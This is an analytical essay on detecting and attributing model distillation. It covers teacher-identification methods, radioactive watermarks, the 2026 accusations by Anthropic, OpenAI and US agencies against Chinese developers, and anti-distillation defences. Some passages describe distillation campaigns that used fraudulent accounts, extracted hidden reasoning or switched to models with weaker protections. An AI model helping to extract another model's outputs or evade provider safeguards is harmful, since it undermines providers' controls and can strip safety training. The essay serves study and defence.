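SFT on a second teacher's outputs quickly hides the first teacher. Jang and colleagues trained students on a further 800 responses from a different teacher. SCOUT identified the new teacher for 16 of 36 students after 40 responses, and for all 36 after 200. In a related experiment with 1,000 responses, they removed the second teacher from the pool of candidates to see whether SCOUT would identify the first. It did so for 6 of 18 students, the rate expected from guessing.

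The first teacher's influence may remain even if an auditor can't detect it. An auditor who sees only text must tell one training history from another by differences in the responses. Let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two histories' distributions of responses to the auditor's prompts (0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap). If the histories are equally likely, no auditor can choose between them with accuracy above $(1+d)/2$, which is 55 percent at $d = 0.1$. A habit that appears only on other prompts could remain undetected.

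A student's teacher is also harder to identify when the candidates include the student's close relatives. Jang and colleagues audited seven R1-trained models, and when they added the other six to each model's candidate pool, SCOUT's correct identifications fell from seven to one. Rawat and colleagues' method still got six right because it could compare each student with its original base model.

An auditor often can't rule out such relatives. Rawat and colleagues compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version and found that R1, released between the two, was the closest candidate. Alibaba may have trained on R1's outputs, but a source common to both models could produce the same result. OpenAI's gpt-oss models had no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest, but both also showed possible traces of OpenAI's o1, so the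 match could reflect a shared ancestor. The researchers call the conclusion highly uncertain.

The true teacher may also be missing from the candidate models. In one test, Rawat and colleagues set the detection threshold without any students of a given teacher, then removed that teacher from the candidates. The method wrongly attributed 5 of 19 students to another model.

AI-written text on the web could also produce false matches. OpenAI's o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set. Rawat and colleagues replaced those characters in o1's text with plain codes and measured how much a model's loss on the text rose, relative to a reference model. The rise was 0.057 to 0.073 for students trained on o1's outputs, and a smaller but detectable 0.007 to 0.037 for three Gemma 3 models that nobody expected to have learned from o1. The Gemma 2 models, which came out before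 o1, showed no such rise. Google may have collected some o1-written text from the web, but the test can't distinguish this from other causes.

### Tracing individual sentences

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, asked which parts of a student's reasoning come from its teacher. They take a solution the student has written and compute each sentence's probability under the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences aren't at a disadvantage. These made-up examples show the four labels, with a threshold of 0.15 for the gap between teacher and original student:

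| Teacher | Original student | Distilled student | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Shared (all within 0.1) |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 | Teacher |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Student |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.70 | Boosted |

A "boosted" sentence was about equally likely under the teacher and the original student, but distillation changed its probability, usually upwards.

In three released models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 percent of the reasoning on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start, where the student analyses the question and plans. In the two smaller models, correct answers contained more teacher sentences and fewer boosted sentences than wrong answers did. Distillation therefore passed on some of the teacher's behaviour and strengthened habits the student already had, including some that were not useful.

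Liu and colleagues then used the labels to choose training data. When they picked the response with the most teacher sentences for each question, a student's average mathematics score was 58.7 percent, compared with 56.2 percent for random choices. Picking the longest response gave 57.9 percent, so most of the gain may have come from length.

In a test with the wrong teacher, a student of R1 was analysed as if gpt-oss-120b had taught it. Teacher sentences became the rarest type, and student sentences became relatively common. This is encouraging, but gpt-oss-120b writes very differently from R1, so a close relative of R1 would have been a harder test.

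The results are less clear when there are several teachers. LIMO-v2 learned from both R1 and QwQ-32B, in unknown proportions. For each teacher, Liu and colleagues added up how much more common teacher sentences were in correct answers than in wrong ones over the first 400 sentence positions. On science questions the total was 9.41 for R1 and 7.66 for QwQ, and on competition mathematics it was 7.09 for R1 and 7.88 for QwQ. They suggest that R1's data helped more with science, where R1 is much stronger than QwQ. But they analysed the teachers separately, so the same sentence could count for both. The threshold also varied between analyses, which makes the totals hard to compare.

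### Behavioural fingerprints of agents

Agents can also be identified by what they do. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, reduced coding agents' trajectories to sequences of actions such as searching, reading, editing and testing. A classifier then matched unseen trajectories to the right agent 85.7 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing.

SWE-agent-LM-32B is a Qwen2.5 model trained on trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The student kept the teacher's full set of actions and used them in similar proportions. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap, the two models were 0.25 apart. Models from different generations of the same family were 0.52 apart on average, and the same model in two different harnesses was 0.53 apart. Both student and teacher were also unusually likely to run a test immediately after creating a file.

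The shared set of actions is weak evidence of inheritance, because both agents ran in the same harness, which determines the available tools. The similar proportions are better evidence, but the study didn't test the original Qwen model in that harness, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from training.

Closer imitation also didn't clearly help the student fix bugs. Its passing runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's action patterns and its failing runs 0.193. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could raise success rates, but a difference of about 0.01 is weak evidence for that.

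### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark is a trace deliberately added to a teacher's outputs, unlike the accidental traces that the methods so far look for. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic's version uses a secret key to influence which wording Claude chooses when it has several equally natural ways to continue a sentence. Readers don't notice the resulting pattern, but someone with the key can test for it.

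A watermark is *radioactive* if a student trained on marked text learns the watermark's bias towards tokens its key favours. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a test for this. At each position in a marked training trace, the auditor gives the student the preceding text and records its most probable next token. If the student has learned the bias, more of these tokens will be ones the key favours than expected by chance.

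If the key favours half the possible tokens at each position, an unaffected student should choose about 5,000 favoured tokens over 10,000 independent positions, with a standard deviation of 50. A student that chooses 5,300 is six standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tests. A statistical test can therefore easily detect a bias of three percentage points, which is far too small for a reader to notice.

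*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports that traces of a watermark were detected in a student model with a p-value below $10^{-10}$ when only 10 percent of its fine-tuning data was watermarked and the auditor had full access to the model. More passes through the data strengthened the signal, while training only a small adapter weakened it. In the *TextSeal* experiments, students learned about as much from watermarked reasoning as from unwatermarked reasoning.

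A student can also inherit a watermark from a teacher's probabilities or scores. In *MarkTune* (2025), a student learned from the token probabilities of a watermarked teacher of the same size, and the detector recognised 91.6 percent of the student's texts, compared with 98.2 percent of the teacher's. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a watermark could reach students that received only numerical scores from a model. The watermark remained detectable after further training, although deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

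A watermark can show that marked text was in the training data, but not how it got there. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark the text they generate. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) adds that the marking applies worldwide, and that a press release written by a person could carry the mark even if Claude only tidied or translated it. If Claude's mark is radioactive, meaning that it leaves detectable traces in models trained on marked text, a developer's model could pick up those traces from ordinary web pages even if the developer never used Claude as a teacher.

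### When a model gives another model's name

Chatbots sometimes introduce themselves as another company's product. This is weak evidence of distillation, though people take it as proof. A model answers a question about its identity by predicting likely text, and the web contains many copied conversations in which the assistant is ChatGPT. A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from those pages alone.

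Suppose that 30 percent of models distilled from ChatGPT sometimes call themselves ChatGPT, and that 20 percent of other models do so because of web text. Seeing a model make this mistake then multiplies the odds of distillation by only 1.5. If the probability that it was distilled from ChatGPT was 25 percent beforehand, it rises to 33 percent.

A correct name is also weak evidence of which model wrote the training data, because a developer can teach a model its name with a few examples or put it in the prompt. Muse Glimmer, for example, could name itself correctly and still be Muse Spark's student, because Meta filtered out the trajectories that identified the teacher.

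## Company and government reports of unauthorised distillation

A company that sells access to a model can spot suspected distillation from its own records, without examining the student model's outputs. The records show which accounts sent requests, how many they sent and what they asked for. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used such records to accuse Chinese developers of training on their models without permission, and three US government agencies made the accusation in stronger terms. The records are good evidence of who used a model but weaker evidence of what the student model gained from it.

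### Authorised use, terms and the law

Distillation works the same way with or without permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, counts it as authorised when it happens inside one company or when an open model's licence allows it (*Issue Brief*, 2026). Meta's training of Muse Glimmer on Muse Spark's trajectories meets the first condition, and training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs meets the second because DeepSeek's licence permits distillation. The Forum's term *adversarial distillation* covers covert or indirect use of a model's outputs, often in breach of its developer's terms.

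AI companies' terms of service, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, usually forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop a competing model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company also doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer can therefore break Anthropic's rules by using Claude, even if it doesn't train a model on the outputs.

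A developer can break a contract without breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused three developers of violating "corporate law", but Anthropic's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. In a later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic alleges payment with stolen cards, which is a crime whatever the purpose.

A provider's legal options against the training itself are less settled. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and some developers may never have agreed to the provider's terms. Anthropic says, for example, that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Copyright may not help either, because US law protects works by human authors, and a provider may own no copyright in text its model wrote. Trade-secret law seems better suited to protecting hidden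 reasoning than to protecting answers the provider has already sold to customers.

### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had conducted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

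The White House took up the issue on 23 April. A memorandum from its science office described "deliberate, industrial-scale" campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In June, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September its figures were much larger, and it accused seven Chinese developers. It published counts for five of them. The daily averages here follow from its totals, with May to July taken as 92 days:

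| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor guide to how heavily each company used Claude. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The June and September figures for Alibaba cannot be added together, because the June figure covers 22 April to 5 June, which overlaps with the period covered by the September figure. The increase from DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report could reflect better detection as well as heavier use.

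The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September in a joint cybersecurity advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, which is Zhipu's name outside China. They said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The seven companies Anthropic accused include Xiaomi and SenseTime but not StepFun.

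Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but by their own account R1 came out in early 2025. They also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its teacher models, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. Data from these two models could have helped DeepSeek train later versions of its models, but not the original R1.

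On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide. Its report, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and describes the campaign as "consistent with" adversarial distillation, a more cautious claim than the agencies made. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

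### How China replied

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the next day, with a spokesperson calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. It offered talks, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

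In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) reported warnings from experts that politicised restrictions would fracture the global innovation ecosystem.

The ministry is right that the technique is common, and the American companies and agencies say so too. But its comparison ignores whether the developer permitted the training. An American company that trains on an open Chinese model is usually doing what the licence allows, while Anthropic is complaining about false identities and the use of a service it doesn't sell in China. The ministry's statement, as Xinhua reports it, does not address the fraudulent accounts or any particular campaign.

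*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another American think tank, notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of GPUs. That denial doesn't settle the distillation claim.

### The fall in harvested data

In October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that "early evidence" showed new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company more specifically as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The number of exchanges, final answers or tool calls they collect may not have fallen as much. The estimate also depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise distillers, so it may miss those who are best at avoiding detection.

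Anthropic's own experiment suggests how much the lost reasoning helps a student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's Chinese account of the announcement, reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. That is a substantial difference of 43 of the benchmark's 500 issues, but the student trained on summaries still fixed about 359. How much of that came from Claude depends on what the student could do before training. Penaloza and colleagues' work with hints also suggests that a model can learn a good deal from another model's actions alone.

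OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported similar results in November. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, gives the main figures from an internal test, in which attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test covered only attacks OpenAI tried, so a new kind of attack could succeed more often. On cybersecurity tasks, student models trained on exact reasoning also beat those trained on summaries, after supervised fine-tuning and a little reinforcement learning.

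These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O'Shei objects that customers also lose reasoning they pay for and need for noticing when an agent is going wrong. OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), and wants Congress to legislate and tighten export controls.

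The US agencies advise providers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers so that the data are less useful, which would also make provenance harder to establish. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it. A researcher who later received the transcripts would know which model produced them, but not that the provider had altered the text.

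### What the counts leave out

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, partly by matching request data to the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, and SCSP labels the figures "provider-reported allegations". Just Security points out that OpenAI, which holds separate records, also accused DeepSeek, which provides some corroboration. However, both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips.

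Even if accurate, exchange counts don't measure training data, because exchanges were used in different ways and each is counted whether or not it became a demonstration. Anthropic attributes over three million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and says that Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, returned Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them, and saved "at least a portion".

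Agent tasks make the total even harder to interpret, because one trajectory can take dozens of exchanges. If all of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came from agent tasks with 50 exchanges each, they would make about three million trajectories. If a quarter of these passed the tests, as in the *Marathoner* project, about 750,000 would remain, close to the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its small Qwen and Llama students. If every exchange were instead a separate question and answer, the training set could be 200 times larger.

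A provider can occasionally see some of the training itself. Anthropic says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which would have given Anthropic such a view. It also says that Claude's reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not say how much of it Alibaba kept or at which stage it was used. Even if the exact training set were known, someone would have to train the same model without Claude's outputs to find out what they changed.

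### Whether distillation drove the companies' progress

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. In February, Anthropic made the milder claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

Heavy use shows that developers valued the data, but it doesn't show that they needed it. Developers need demonstrations mainly to start RL, and Reflection AI, for example, credits RL with most of Beam's improvement. American companies also buy demonstrations from human experts, and Chinese experts could write them too, though this would be slower and more expensive than using a model's outputs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, without any demonstrations. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages,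 but it solved difficult mathematics problems. Once RL is under way, developers have to build varied tasks, write tests the model can't cheat on and keep training stable, and a teacher model's traces help little with this work.

This argument is convincing for mathematics, where Zheng and colleagues found that long RL erased the differences between three teachers. It is weaker for agents. In *ASTER*, students that rarely used a tool at the start of RL tended to keep using it rarely, and Lauffer and colleagues' coding agent got much worse when it trained on its own successes. A developer without a strong outside teacher might therefore need more time, or more human demonstrations, to reach the same point with agents.

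The Chinese companies also seem to have used Claude for more than demonstrations. Anthropic says DeepSeek used it as a reward model for RL, Zhipu had it write tasks and solutions, and Alibaba used it to help build RL environments. If a shortage of good tasks and tests is what limits RL, this help may have been more valuable than the demonstrations. The label "distillation" fits grading a student model's answers, since Claude is then acting as a teacher, but it doesn't fit helping engineers write software, which American developers also have their own models do.

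Benchmark scores don't settle the dispute. SCSP reproduces a chart of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore happened before or just as the campaigns in the advisory began, though the agencies date them to "at least late 2024", so they may have started earlier. SCSP warns that the narrowing doesn't prove distillation caused it, and credits Chinese engineers with genuine gains.

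The defences introduced in 2026 may provide a better test of the agencies' claim that hidden reasoning from American models is the core of Chinese progress. If the claim is right, and Anthropic and OpenAI have cut off most of that reasoning, the next Chinese models should fall further behind. If they keep pace, the claim will look much weaker. The test is imperfect, because the Chinese companies can still train on data they collected earlier and use less protected models or their own as teachers. Distillation seems likely to have saved them time and money, but the stronger claim that their progress depends on it remains unproven.

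### Whether safeguards are lost

The American companies also present distillation as a safety problem. In February, Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". The Frontier Model Forum says that distilled models learn little, if any, of the teacher's safety training. None of these three documents includes a test of a distilled model. The term "safeguards" can also mean several things that behave differently in training.

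Some safeguards, such as identity checks, account bans and classifiers that block dangerous requests, run in the provider's systems rather than in the model, so a student model cannot learn them from the teacher's text. Anthropic is plainly right that distillation does not carry these safeguards over, although the student's developer could build its own.

A student model can learn refusals if its training data contain them, but ordinary filtering tends to remove them. For example, a developer collecting bug fixes keeps the attempts that pass the tests, and a refusal never passes. The student then has to learn refusals from its own developer's safety training, which may be weaker or just different. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. Distillation can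 therefore also teach a student new restrictions, if the developer asks for them.

A student model may inherit general dispositions from its teacher, such as how readily it accepts harm to reach a goal. In Tang and Yen's experiments, training on a teacher's correct science answers changed how often students avoided harm, but had no consistent effect on their willingness to answer harmful requests. A distilled model could therefore inherit some of its teacher's caution without its refusals, or inherit a bad disposition that refusal tests would not reveal. Tang and Yen used students with about 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a frontier model trained on Claude's reasoning is unknown.

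The teacher's safeguards can also limit which skills a distiller obtains. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity data from Claude Fable, gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the results, and turned to models whose protections it judged weaker. However, Anthropic also says its research found that distillation can help a student reach dangerous capabilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the data contain little about either subject. General reasoning carries over, so blocking dangerous topics gives only partial protection.

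The danger of a model without safeguards also depends on how its developer releases it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune away its refusals, whether it learned them from Claude, from human examples or from its own developer's RL. To isolate the effect of distillation, a researcher would train one copy of a base model on an outside teacher's traces and another on demonstrations from a different source, give both the same later training, and compare their responses to harmful requests. A separate test would cover choices like those in ManagerBench, where the model can cause harm that nobody requested.
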